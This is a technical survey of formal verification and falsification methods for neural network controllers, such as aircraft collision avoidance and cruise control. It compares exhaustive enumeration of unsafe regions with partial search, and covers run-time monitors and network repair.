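| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 21,800 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 19,000 | 3.66 |
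| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 18,600 | 4.45 |

The eight runs took about 28 hours in total and listed 113,874 regions.

The number of regions accounts for little of the difference in time. The longest list has 9.4 times as many regions as the shortest nonempty one but took only 1.5 times as long to produce. Going from no regions to about 5,000 increased the time much more, from around 20 minutes to four hours.

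The two safe networks were probably quick to check because they needed only about a tenth as many queries as the others, not because they were safe. The program builds the queries from the property and the chosen input and output ranges before it reads the network's weights. The properties for the two safe networks were less complicated.

### A rough cost model

The table suggests that the total time has one part that grows with the number of queries and another that grows with the number of regions. We fitted a simple formula to the eight rows:

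time ≈ 0.7 seconds × queries + 0.25 seconds × regions

This is our own calculation, not a result from the paper.

| Previous advisory | Queries (hours) | Regions (hours) | Estimated total | Difference from measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | −6% |
| Do not descend | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | +25% |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | 2.43 | 3.43 | 5.86 | +8% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 2.55 | 2.41 | 4.95 | −4% |
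| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | 3.62 | 0.37 | 3.99 | −2% |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | 4.24 | 0.79 | 5.03 | +3% |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | 3.69 | 0.37 | 4.06 | +11% |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | 3.62 | 0.54 | 4.16 | −6% |

Six of the eight estimates are within about 8% of the measured time, and another is off by 11%. The remaining estimate is off by 25%, but that is only four minutes.

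The formula also shows why comparing the longest and shortest lists is misleading. The network with 49,428 regions needed a third fewer queries than the one with 5,259, which offset much of the time added by its longer list. According to the formula, regions account for almost 60% of the first network's time and 9% of the second's. A safe network with 19,000 queries would still take about 3.7 hours.

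Eight rows are very few for fitting even two numbers, and all come from one tool, one computer and networks of the same size. The table also leaves out the spurious regions that the filter rejected, so the formula's time per query includes the time spent on them.

These timings don't carry over to other controllers. The larger cruise-control network needed 20 queries, and the filter rejected 1,889 spurious regions. If each rejection had taken 0.25 seconds, the run would have lasted at least eight minutes, but it took 87 seconds. The solver may have been faster because the cruise-control formulas have two unknowns instead of three.

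The form of the model is probably more useful than its numbers. Before starting the analysis, an engineer can count the queries for a new property, time a few hundred chosen at random, and multiply their average time by the total number of queries. This estimate could be too low if a few queries take much longer than the rest.

### When the number of regions does set the time

Drammis and colleagues found that run time grew linearly with the number of regions. This doesn't contradict the collision-avoidance results, because their program lists all activation regions, not only those with violations. It does a limited amount of work on each region and never searches safe space that adds nothing to the list.

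Mosaic's verifier also has to check safe activation regions, which aren't in the table. Run times might well correlate more closely with the total number of regions than with the number of violating ones.

The parallel study also shows how quickly the number of regions and the run time rise when a network has many inputs. The networks had two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 ReLUs and took images with 196, 441 or 784 pixels as input. Adding two ReLUs to each layer increased both the number of regions and the run time about tenfold. With hundreds of inputs, a new ReLU can cut almost every existing region in two, so four new ones can multiply the number of regions by up to 16. With three inputs, adding two ReLUs to a single layer of 15 raises the maximum number of regions only from 576 to 834. Larger images had a smaller effect than extra ReLUs, presumably because the networks already had far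 more inputs than ReLUs.

The network whose tasks took 43 seconds on average had 15 ReLUs per layer and therefore 32,768 tasks. That comes to about 390 hours of processor time, or about four hours when split among the 99 workers. A laptop analyzed collision-avoidance networks with nine times as many ReLUs in a similar time, because they had only three inputs and the program didn't need to list every region.

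More workers would have shortened the wait further, but only up to a point. The program gives each first-layer cell to a single worker, so the run can't finish before the largest cell does. A curve that Drammis and colleagues fitted to their results suggests that no cell in a network of this size holds more than about 0.014% of the regions. By that estimate, the job could use roughly 7,000 workers.

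Mosaic's queries would also be easy to divide among several machines, because each covers a separate piece of the input space. This would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. N3V runs the queries one after another, although the verifier it calls uses several threads.

### Fewer inputs and smaller networks

The best evidence on how inputs and network size affect the work of enumeration comes from barrier certificates. A neural barrier certificate is a network whose output is zero or positive on a set of safe states that the system cannot leave. To check one, a program lists the activation regions where the output reaches zero, which we call boundary regions. It then tests in each whether the system could cross from the positive to the negative side.

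In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues timed such a program on systems with two to six state variables. The table gives the times relative to the fastest two-input case. Every network in the table has a single hidden layer.

| Inputs | ReLUs | Relative run time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 7 |
| 3 | 32 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 24 |
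| 4 | 32 | 23 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,569 |
| 6 | 20 | 5,101 |

Full enumeration took about 5,000 times as long for a network with six inputs and 20 ReLUs as for one with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. Doubling the ReLUs from 32 to 64 multiplied the time by 7 with two inputs and by 17 with three. The number of inputs doesn't explain all of the difference between the systems, because their equations of motion also differ.

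An engineer can sometimes remove an input by holding it at one value, but the result then covers only that value. Teuber and colleagues did this in effect by assuming that intruders fly level, since the intruder's climb rate would otherwise be a fourth varying quantity.

Making the network smaller also helps, but it may make the controller worse. In the image classifiers that Drammis and colleagues studied, networks with more regions were more accurate. When they arranged 24 ReLUs in one, two or three layers, the deeper networks had fewer regions and lower accuracy. This link between regions and accuracy may not hold for controllers, which usually have far fewer inputs.

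### Tighter ranges and simpler checks

Halving the range of each of three inputs leaves an eighth of the input space. If the activation regions are spread evenly, the program has about an eighth as many to search. This saves time only if the engineer doesn't need to check the other seven eighths, for example because the invariant excludes them. Dividing the full space into eight boxes and checking them all would save no time.

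The size of the input space also explains why some verification tools can handle much larger networks than others. Tools that check whether small changes to an image can alter a classifier's output sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they examine only a tiny neighborhood of each image. N3V covers a controller's whole operating range, and the largest networks it had verified by 2024 had 270 ReLUs.

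The cost also depends on the test applied to each region. An earlier exact method for barrier certificates had to consider every combination of boundary regions that meet at a point. If ten regions meet, there are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations. Ren and colleagues proved that checking each region separately is enough, so ten regions need at most ten checks. Their program was faster in all but one of the cases that both methods finished, usually by a factor of 2 to 25.

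### Training for fewer regions

An engineer who controls the training can also try to produce a network with fewer regions to check. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, do this for barrier functions. (The lead author is Hongchao Zhang, not the Zhang of PREMAP.) Their method adds a penalty during training that makes neighboring parts of the boundary share the same on/off patterns:

1. The program selects the training points where the barrier's output is close to zero.
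2. It sorts these points into clusters, so that it doesn't force distant parts of the boundary to be alike.
3. It replaces each ReLU's on/off state with a smooth value between 0 and 1, because standard training cannot work with abrupt switches.
4. It penalizes the squared differences between these values for each pair of points in the same cluster.

The strength of the penalty is adjustable. The table shows the number of boundary regions for an aircraft avoiding an obstacle (three inputs) and a spacecraft approaching another spacecraft (six inputs).

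| Task and network | No penalty | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 4 layers of 16 | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 |
| Spacecraft, 2 layers of 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 |
| Spacecraft, 4 layers of 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 |
| Spacecraft, 2 layers of 16 | Timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 |

At full strength, the penalty cut the number of boundary regions for the four-layer spacecraft network by a factor of ten, and the barrier still covered the same share of the safe states. The widest spacecraft network had too many boundary regions for verification to finish without the penalty. A weak penalty made almost no difference in the other cases. Coverage fell most for a smaller obstacle network, where the strongest penalty reduced the number of boundary regions from 40 to 13 and the covered share of the safe states from 92% to 86%.

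In the same experiments, the effect of network size again depended on the inputs. With a penalty of strength 1, widening the layers from 8 to 16 ReLUs multiplied the number of boundary regions by about 5 for the obstacle task and by 74 for the spacecraft.

SEEV also speeds up the check itself by moving from one boundary region to the next, so it never visits regions away from the boundary. Like the program of Vaisi and colleagues, it covers one connected piece at a time. Zhang and colleagues' runs with more than 2,000 boundary regions took about 4 to 12 milliseconds per region. A network with eight inputs and 3,984 boundary regions took 22 seconds, whereas the earlier exact method had not finished after three hours. The number of ReLUs affected the running time much less than the number of boundary regions did. For a system with two inputs, a network with 1,024 ReLUs had only 15 boundary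 regions and took 3.3 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on barrier functions, not on controllers. A similar penalty might reduce the number of counterexample regions in a controller, but the time saved would depend on which parts of the enumeration take the most time. According to our cost model, a tenfold reduction would save about half the time for the network whose previous advisory was "descend at 1,500 ft/min", but only 8% for "strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min". The saving would be larger if the penalty also reduced the number of safe regions, because each query would then take less time.

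## Choosing between exhaustive search and a faster partial search

A partial search looks for violations without covering the whole input space. It often finds one in seconds, but it can't prove there are no others. Partial methods differ in how much an engineer learns when they find nothing.

### What each partial method returns

In random simulation, a program runs the controller or the whole control loop on randomly drawn inputs, records the inputs that fail, and estimates the failure rate. If n independent samples all pass, the failure rate is below about 4.6/n with 99% confidence. For example, the highway controller of Prebet and colleagues passed 1,000 tests (see "Checking the listed regions and putting them to use"), which alone shows only that its failure rate under the test conditions is probably below 0.46%.

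Most other methods score how close an input comes to violating the property. For the example network, the score could be y − 0.5, which is zero or positive when the input is unsafe.

A gradient attack starts from a random input and takes small steps that raise the score. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use the step

x ← x + κ · sign(gradient of the score at x)

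where κ is the step size, and move x back into the permitted range if it leaves. With κ = 0.1, an attack on the example network that starts at (0.3, 0.9) goes to (0.4, 1) and then to (0.5, 1), which is unsafe. But in the left triangle the output is zero everywhere, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. A quarter of random starting points lie in this triangle. Ten independent starts would almost certainly include one outside it, but real networks can have flat areas or local peaks that trap far more of the starts.

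A particle swarm needs no gradients. Many points move through the input space at once, each drawn toward the best point it has found so far and the best point any of them has found, so a point in the flat triangle can still leave it. But the shared best point tends to pull the whole swarm toward one patch of the unsafe set, so finding other patches may take several swarms.

Hu and colleagues describe a third generator, a small network trained to turn random numbers into failing states. They don't compare the three directly. Two of their examples use only the gradient attack, and one adds a swarm of 1,000 points that moves for 60 steps. In each example, an SMT solver checks the controller after the search stops finding violations. If the solver finds a violation, the program samples around it and resumes training.

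Other methods estimate where the failures lie. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then samples where a violation seems likely. *Part-X* (2021) divides the input space and fits such a model to each piece. It classifies a piece when the predictions are clear enough, and otherwise splits it and samples again, down to a minimum size. It then estimates the failing volume and the probability that any failure exists.

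The minimum piece size limits how finely Part-X can locate unsafe regions. If the smallest piece spans a twentieth of the range of each of three inputs, it covers 1/8,000 of the space. The estimates also depend on the Gaussian process describing the system well, which it may not do if the controller changes its action abruptly.

| Method | What it needs | What finding no violation means |
|---|---|---|
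| Random simulation | A system or simulator to run | The violation rate is probably below 4.6/n |
| Gradient attack | Gradients of the score | There was no violation on the paths tried |
| Particle swarm | The score at each point | There was no violation at the points tried |
| Part-X | The score at each point | Larger failures are unlikely, if the model fits |
| Exhaustive enumeration | The network's weights and a formal property | There is no violation |

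### How many samples it takes

By the same calculation as for ε-ProVe, a random search that is to hit an unsafe set with 99% probability, when the set covers a share f of the inputs, needs

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f)

samples, rounded up. The time depends on what each sample involves. Marzari and colleagues ran an ACAS Xu network two million times per second. A simulation of the whole control loop is much slower, and the last column assumes 100 per second.

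| Unsafe share | Samples | Network alone | Whole control loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 152 | Under 1 ms | 1.5 s |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2 ms | 46 s |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 s | 13 hours |
| One in a billion | 4.6 billion | 38 minutes | 1.5 years |

The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects f. A fault that spans a tenth of each input's range covers 1% of the space when there are two inputs and one hundred-millionth of it when there are eight. Random search would need 459 samples with two inputs and about 460 million with eight.

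Finding every unsafe patch takes longer than finding one. Suppose the unsafe 3% consists of 100 equal patches. A program still needs only 152 samples for a 99% chance of hitting at least one patch, but it needs about 30,700 for the same chance of hitting all 100. If the patches differ in size, the smallest one largely determines the time. An engineer rarely knows how small that patch is, so has no clear point at which to stop sampling.

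Random search also becomes less useful as the controller improves. About 3% of the inputs to Teuber and colleagues' larger cruise-control network led to unsafe actions, so 152 random samples would probably have found one. After retraining, all the remaining failures were at gaps up to 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. That region covers about four millionths of the input range, so a random search would need at least 1.1 million samples to have a 99% chance of finding a failure.

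Even that many samples would take only about half a second at the speed above, while the full analysis of the retrained network took 124 seconds. For a small network and a property that needs only one pass, random search often finds a fault faster. Enumeration takes longer, but it also proves that nothing unsafe is left outside the box.

### When the first counterexample arrives

Teuber and colleagues also recorded when their exhaustive runs on the vertical collision-avoidance networks found the first counterexample. The table lists the six unsafe networks, starting with the one that has the most unsafe regions.

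| Previous advisory | Counterexample regions | First counterexample | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | 49,428 | 0.04 h | 0.7% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 34,658 | 0.08 h | 1.5% |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | 11,323 | 0.36 h | 7% |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | 7,846 | 0.53 h | 12% |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | 5,360 | 0.97 h | 24% |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | 5,259 | 1.39 h | 38% |

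The search found the first unsafe region later in networks that had fewer of them. An engineer who only needed to know whether a network was unsafe could have stopped at that first region and saved between 62% and 99% of the search time.

The last row also shows why an unfinished exhaustive run is weak evidence of safety. After an hour, the program had completed more than a quarter of the run and found none of the network's 5,259 unsafe regions. If these had been spread evenly through the run, the first would have appeared within about three seconds. They were evidently concentrated in the later queries. Running the queries in random order would probably have found an unsafe region sooner.

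A random search might have been faster still. A program that tests two million inputs per second can test ten billion in 1.39 hours, which gives it a 99% chance of finding an unsafe set that covers one part in two billion of the input space. But random search could not have proved that the two safe networks were safe, no matter how many inputs it tested.

### The airship that passed its tests

The airship controller described under "When the filter runs out of time" passed 30,000 test steps, but the 4.1-hour enumeration confirmed violations in 72 regions. Teuber and colleagues had trained it for 1.4 million steps in uniformly random turbulence and expected the analysis to show that it was safe or nearly safe.

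Test flights can miss crashes that need a rare sequence of gusts. If a crash takes six gusts in a row, each from the worst tenth of the possible range, only one sequence in a million would cause it. Even if all 30,000 test steps were independent, which successive steps of a flight are not, they would show only that the crash rate is probably below one in 6,500 steps.

The two methods in this comparison differed in what they tested as well as in how much they searched. The simulation looked for crashes under typical wind, while the enumeration looked for single actions that could lead to a crash under the worst wind. A program could also have sampled random states and checked the controller's action in each against the safety formula. If the unsafe regions are large, this would probably have exposed the fault in seconds. An engineer who has a formula for safe actions should therefore run this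 check as well as simulate whole trips.

### Using enumeration to guide training

Exhaustive and partial search can also work together, as they do in Clement and colleagues' method for training safety certificates. Their certificate is a network V that should be zero or negative at a state only if the state is safe and a fixed backup controller starting there keeps V at or below zero. A violation is a state where V is zero or negative but either condition fails.

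An earlier method searches for violations with a gradient attack, trains on them, and calls an exact verifier when the attack stops finding any. If the attack has missed a violation, that call is wasted and training has to continue. Clement and colleagues replace the attack with a rough enumeration:

1. A random forest proposes boxes that should together cover most of the violations, much as in RF-ProVe.
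2. The program samples states from the boxes, discards those that turn out to be fine, and trains on the rest.
3. If the boxes yield too few violations, the program searches near the ones it already knows.
4. After a set number of rounds without new violations, the exact verifier either certifies the network or returns a counterexample.

Errors in the boxes don't affect the guarantee, because it depends only on the verifier's result. The table compares the two methods. "Coverage" is the share of truly safe states that the certificate includes. The figures are averages over three random initializations.

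| Task | State variables | Coverage, attack | Coverage, enumeration | Time, attack | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Racing car | 4 | None | 61.6% | Over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

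Enumeration was faster on every task, usually at least four times faster. The exact speedups are uncertain because the attack's times on the unicycle and the robot arm varied by more than their averages. Coverage improved clearly only on the robot arm and the racing car. On the cart, the boxes fit the curved border of the unsafe set poorly.

Clement and colleagues also tried uniform random sampling in place of the boxes. On the pendulum, which has two state variables, training took 1,934 rounds with random sampling and 1,563 with the boxes. On the robot arm, which has six, random sampling had produced no certificate after 5,000 rounds, while enumeration needed 2,129. The boxes therefore make little difference with two state variables, but with six they can determine whether training succeeds.

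### Searching for avoidable failures

The exact verifier in the last step isn't available for some systems. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) studies neural controllers that manage computer networks, for example by deciding how fast to send data. Verifying one would require a mathematical model of the controller, the operating system and every queue along the route.

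Ordinary partial searches also work badly here. A gradient attack on the controller's 69 observations can produce combinations of values that could not occur in a real network, such as heavy packet loss on an uncongested link. A search for the worst performance tends to find outages in which every controller fails.

The tool REGUARD instead looks for conditions under which the controller does much worse than it could have. It runs the controller and several conventional methods under the same conditions and measures how much worse the controller performs than the best of them. A second learning program chooses the conditions step by step to make this difference as large as possible.

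In the worst conditions REGUARD found, Sage, a controller for sending data, performed 63.8% worse than the best alternative, compared with 1.7% worse on normal traffic. This gap was 1.6 times as large as the one found by random search, the strongest competing method for Sage. For Park, which distributes jobs among servers, the gap was 43.5%, or 6.2 times as large as the one found by the best competing method. Park kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle.

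The gaps that REGUARD finds are losses of performance rather than violations of a safety property, but its guarantee is typical of partial search. Any gap it finds is a proven lower bound on the worst gap. Hè and colleagues also prove an upper bound, but it depends on how close the search came to the best possible result, which is hard to know in practice.

REGUARD also turns the failures it finds into simple rules that correct the controller's action in risky states. After three rounds of searching and adding rules, the largest gap it could find for Sage fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. The controller is probably much better with these rules, but part of the drop could be because the search misses failures that are now harder to find.

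*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) analyzes conventional control programs, where a program with k branches can take k^H paths over H steps. The tool bounds the behavior of whole groups of paths and discards the groups that are provably safe. A partial search then looks for failures in the remaining groups, starting with the most suspicious. This cut the search time by up to 98.27%, a speedup of about 58 times. The discarded groups are proven safe even if the search finds nothing, as long as the model of the plant is accurate to within its stated error.

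### Where partial search is the better choice

Partial search is often the only option for large networks, because random simulation and swarms only have to run the network, whatever its size. For image inputs, a complete list of unsafe regions would also be of little use, because most combinations of pixel values don't look like anything a camera would record.

If the plant's equations are unknown, no one can prove how the system behaves over time without first building a model and bounding its error. Simulation can run on the most detailed simulator available, or on the real machine, so it can reveal faults that a simplified model leaves out and that even a complete enumeration of that model cannot find.

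Early in development, listing every unsafe region is usually a waste of time. The next round of training changes the network and makes the list obsolete, and the first few counterexamples often reveal a mistake in the reward or the training data. A full list becomes more useful once quick searches stop finding counterexamples.

### A decision procedure

1. **Start with a quick search.** Sample a few million inputs against the property and run a gradient attack from many starting points. If the system has a simulator, simulate whole trips as well. If these searches find serious faults, correct them before doing anything more expensive.

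2. **Decide whether the intended use needs a guarantee.** A safety proof does, and so does a fallback controller that relies on a list of bad inputs. Debugging, comparing early versions and collecting training examples do not. For a violation rate, random sampling is usually enough.

3. **Choose a method for the size of the problem.** The limits in the table are rough and come from the run times in earlier sections.

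| Controller | If the use needs a guarantee | If finding faults is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 inputs, up to about 300 ReLUs | Exact enumeration | Random sampling, then gradient attacks |
| 4–8 inputs, up to about 500 ReLUs | An outer approximation of the unsafe set; exact enumeration if a trial run is fast enough | Gradient attacks, swarms or random-forest boxes |
| More inputs, images or larger networks | A proof for a smaller input range, or a check on each action during operation | Simulation and guided search |
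| Any size, plant without known equations | A proof for a model with a bounded error | Swarms, Part-X or a search like REGUARD's |

4. **Estimate the cost before starting a full run**, as described under "A rough cost model". If it is too high, narrow the input ranges, train a smaller network or accept an outer approximation.

5. **If a full run has to stop early, keep the unfinished part.** The queries already completed are settled, but a fallback controller must treat everything in the remaining ones as unsafe.

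## Checking the listed regions and putting them to use

An exhaustive run can end with thousands of polytopes, too many to read one by one. Before acting on the list, an engineer has to find out which entries are real faults, how large they are and which ones belong together. The engineer can then use the list to guide retraining, to set when a fallback controller takes over, or to find where to change the network directly.

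### Checking the entries

The quickest check is to run the deployed network on one input from each region and put the result into the original formula. If the property holds at that input, the region may be one the SMT filter left undecided, or the deployed network may differ from the copy the verifier analyzed. The input should lie well inside the unsafe part, because rounding can change the result at the edge.

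The next step is to measure how much of each region is unsafe. In the example network with a limit of 0.5, three quarters of the right triangle is unsafe, compared with a quarter of the top and bottom triangles. Sampling a thousand random points from a region estimates its unsafe share to within about five percentage points, with 99% confidence. The program can evaluate the region's affine function, which it already has, at these points instead of running the network.

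Grouping neighboring regions turns a list of regions into a list of faults. Comparing every pair among 15,000 regions would take more than 100 million tests. But two activation regions that share a face usually differ in only one ReLU, so a program can find neighbors by flipping the ReLUs in a region's on/off pattern one at a time and checking whether each new pattern is on the list. For 11,059 regions of a network with 32 ReLUs, this takes about 354,000 lookups. The program must also check that the shared face contains an unsafe input, since two regions can touch where both are safe.

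Simulation shows whether a violation can lead to a crash. Teuber and colleagues started cruise-control simulations inside the listed regions and found a crash that began with a wrong action at a gap of about 5 and a relative speed of about −25. Full braking would have stopped the approach within a distance of about 3.

### The highway study

Prebet and colleagues ran simulations starting from each region in a list. Their controller drives a car that follows another in a single lane, and it chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. They analyzed two networks trained in the highway-env simulator.

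The original network came from the simulator's default training setup. For the second network, 80% of the training runs started in states where braking could still prevent a crash, and the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision. The second network was also smaller, with only two layers of 16 neurons, to make the analysis faster.

| | Original network | Smaller network |
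|---|---|---|
| Cars covered by the property | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Analysis time | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Crashes from listed regions, default simulator | 538 (4%) | 4,852 (44%) |
| Crashes from listed regions, front car brakes hard | 3,593 (24%) | 8,713 (79%) |
| Crashes in 1,000 random tests, front car brakes hard | 996 | 0 |

The smaller network passed all 1,000 random tests, but it crashed when started from most of the listed regions with the front car braking hard. Random tests rarely reach the states where this network fails, so they missed these crashes.

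The region counts don't reliably indicate how often the networks crash. The original network has only about a third more regions than the smaller one, yet it crashed in almost every random test. The two columns also describe different tasks. For the smaller network, Prebet and colleagues assumed that the car can always brake at 5 m/s², while the original specification allows the car's brakes to be weaker than those of the car in front.

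When the front car braked hard, the car controlled by the original network crashed from 24% of the listed regions but in 99.6% of the random tests. This difference is puzzling. The random tests limited the controlled car's brakes to the weakest permitted force, which may explain part of it if the simulations from the listed regions did not.

### Why many regions gave no crash

The property requires the controller to be ready for the front car to brake as hard as it can at any moment. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, both can brake at 5 m/s², and the controller decides once per second. The cars' positions are 15 m apart, and anything less than 5 m, the length of a car, counts as a collision.

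If both cars brake now, each travels 40 m before it stops, and the distance stays at 15 m. If the controller idles for a second first, its car travels 60 m. The distance would then have to be more than 25 m to be safe, so idling at 15 m is a violation. But if the front car keeps driving at 20 m/s, the controller can idle forever without a crash.

The default simulator controls the front car with the Intelligent Driver Model, which was created to study traffic jams and seldom makes the car brake hard. When Prebet and colleagues made the front car brake hard, the number of crashes from the original network's regions rose from 538 to 3,593.

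Another reason is probably that the network can correct an unsafe choice at its next decision, before the distance becomes too short. The starting point also matters, because solvers often return an input at which the property only just fails. A region that gave no crash may still contain starting points that lead to one. Simulating from several points in each region, including the corner with the worst violation, would be a stronger test.

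### Errors in the simulator

Braking would have avoided all 538 of the original network's crashes in the default simulator, as expected from the safety proof. For the smaller network, however, 181 cases in the default simulator and 40 in the hard-braking one ended in a crash even when the car made an emergency stop, which should be impossible under the proof.

The cause was the simulator's time step. The simulator moves the cars in steps and treats their speed as constant during each one. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If each step uses the speed at its start, the calculated distance is 41 m with 10 steps per second and 40.1 m with 100. A car with 40.5 m of free road would therefore crash only in the coarser simulation.

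With a finer time step, the crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but in almost all of these cases the network's own action still caused a crash. Replaying each crash with an action proved safe is therefore a useful check. If the crash still happens, the simulator, the model or the list contains an error.

The simulator also differed from the written specification. According to the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the configuration used for the networks supplied with the case study, it instead lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate toward 15 m/s after "brake". Prebet and colleagues' proof did not apply to the supplied networks, so they had to train new ones that control acceleration directly.

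A mismatch like this can make a correct list look wrong or hide the errors in an incorrect one. Prebet and colleagues followed the specification wherever the two differed. Without a specification, an engineer would have to find out which of the two describes the real car.

### Retraining from the listed regions

Training rarely covers the states where a controller fails, but the list of unsafe regions makes it possible to start training runs there. Teuber and colleagues gave their larger cruise-control network two further rounds of training, starting about 13% of the runs inside the listed regions. They chose that share because it worked best.

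The two rounds reduced the unsafe inputs from about 3% of the total to the small box near zero distance described under "How many samples it takes". Teuber and colleagues propose a backup controller that brakes fully inside this box. The envelope always permits full braking, so the network and the backup together satisfy the property over the whole analyzed range, and the proof then covers trips of any length within that range. One box is much easier for the backup to use than thousands of polytopes, because the controller only has to compare two numbers with fixed limits.

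Retraining the network to remove most of the unsafe set, then handling the rest with a simple rule, is probably a good general approach. The rule needs a fallback action that is safe everywhere in the remaining region. Full braking works for a car following another car, but an aircraft between two others may have no such action.

### Fallback controllers and run-time monitors

If thousands of regions remain, a fallback controller needs a fast way to check whether the current input is in one of them. Running the network already gives the on/off pattern of its ReLUs, so the program can check for that pattern in a table of listed regions with a single lookup, however long the list is. The fallback then takes over in the whole region, including its safe part, unless the program also checks the exact condition.

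A run-time monitor doesn't need the list at all. It puts the current state and the network's chosen action into the safety formula and intervenes if the formula fails. Prebet and colleagues tested two versions on the original highway network:

- VeriPhy replaces an unsafe action with the fallback action.
- Justified Speculative Control (JSC) picks the permitted action that the network rates most highly.

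When the front car braked hard, the network without a monitor crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs and earned an average reward of 5.44. With either monitor, it never crashed and earned an average of 16.47. JSC gave the network more freedom than VeriPhy did, idling in 6.3% of the time steps, while VeriPhy never idled.

The monitors also depend on the model. JSC normally intervenes only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulator differed from the model so often that this rule would have switched JSC off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state was in the invariant. They also had to widen the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified range.

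Even if a monitor is available, the list helps in deciding whether to rely on it. A network that the monitor constantly overrides performs much like the fallback, and the share of usual operating states that are unsafe roughly indicates how often the monitor will override the network. If the monitor is slow, the list can also be used to run it only in regions where it might have to intervene.

### Repairing the network directly

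In 2021, Yang and colleagues turned the exact unsafe regions into training examples. The network is affine within each region, so its worst violation there is at a corner of the unsafe part. Their program adds these corners to the training data, replacing each unsafe output with the nearest safe one. For the right triangle of the example network, it would add the corners (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the output is 1, with a new target just below 0.5.

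After each round of training, the program recalculates the unsafe regions. It stops when none remain and the network is still accurate enough. This repaired all 11 unsafe HorizontalCAS networks. Nine of them took two or three rounds and less than a minute each, while the other two took 11 and 14 rounds and about 8 and 18 minutes. Accuracy changed by between −0.31 and +2.25 percentage points.

For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, where there are no correct outputs to copy, Yang and colleagues start a training run at each corner and penalize unsafe actions.

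These repairs deal with actions that are wrong in themselves. A crash can also result from an action taken many steps earlier, when the system could still have avoided it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes ReachECO, a method for this case. It works on controllers that are digital circuits made of lookup tables, not on ReLU networks. These circuits divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each.

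1. The program calculates which boxes of states the system could reach at each step, until one of them might lead to a forbidden state.
2. To save time, the program merges boxes in the same cell. When it finds a failure, it repeats the calculation without merging, and drops the failure if it disappears.
3. It looks for a different action that keeps the system safe. If there is none, it goes back a step and looks for a safe sequence of actions from there.
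4. A solver chooses one action for each cell so that all the corrections fit together, and tries to stay close to the original controller.
5. The program resumes the calculation from the earliest step that the change could affect.

Kresse and colleagues tested this on five cruise-control circuits that had crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. The method made all five provably safe for unlimited time and raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. The table compares it with other repair methods that also had a formula for the states where a crash is unavoidable. Actions range from −1 to 1.

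| Repair method | Controller | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Circuit | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Reachability analysis and retraining | Circuit | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| NCubeV's regions and retraining | ReLU network | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| NCubeV's regions and local patches | ReLU network | No | 88 s (repair only) | 1.2% | 0.003 |

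The times don't give a fair ranking, because the methods repaired different kinds of controllers. The ReLU network was also safer to begin with, which partly explains why its patches were so small. NCubeV could not check the patched network because the patches gave it a structure that the tool doesn't support.

ReachECO took 19 seconds without the formula for unavoidable crashes. The competing method, which fine-tunes a ReLU network with a safety-based reward, left some crashes in all five of its runs.

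### Why a repaired controller needs another check

Retraining can create new unsafe regions, because each weight in a network affects its output in many states. In the comparison above, retraining changed the action in about half of the ReLU network's states, although it targeted only the unsafe ones. Many of those changes were tiny, since the count includes any difference above a millionth. But even a tiny change can cause a violation where the old action was barely safe.

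Yang and colleagues found that repairing one property never caused a violation of another. They think this is because their three properties cover separate parts of the input space. Their program checked only those three, so it would not have detected a new fault elsewhere.

A patch that changes the controller's actions only in the listed states is safer. If the list is complete and the property can be checked one state at a time, replacing every unsafe action with a permitted one cannot create a violation. A lookup-table circuit can be patched this way. But a ReLU network's output is continuous, so a patch generally has to taper off gradually across a region's border, which changes some actions just outside the region.

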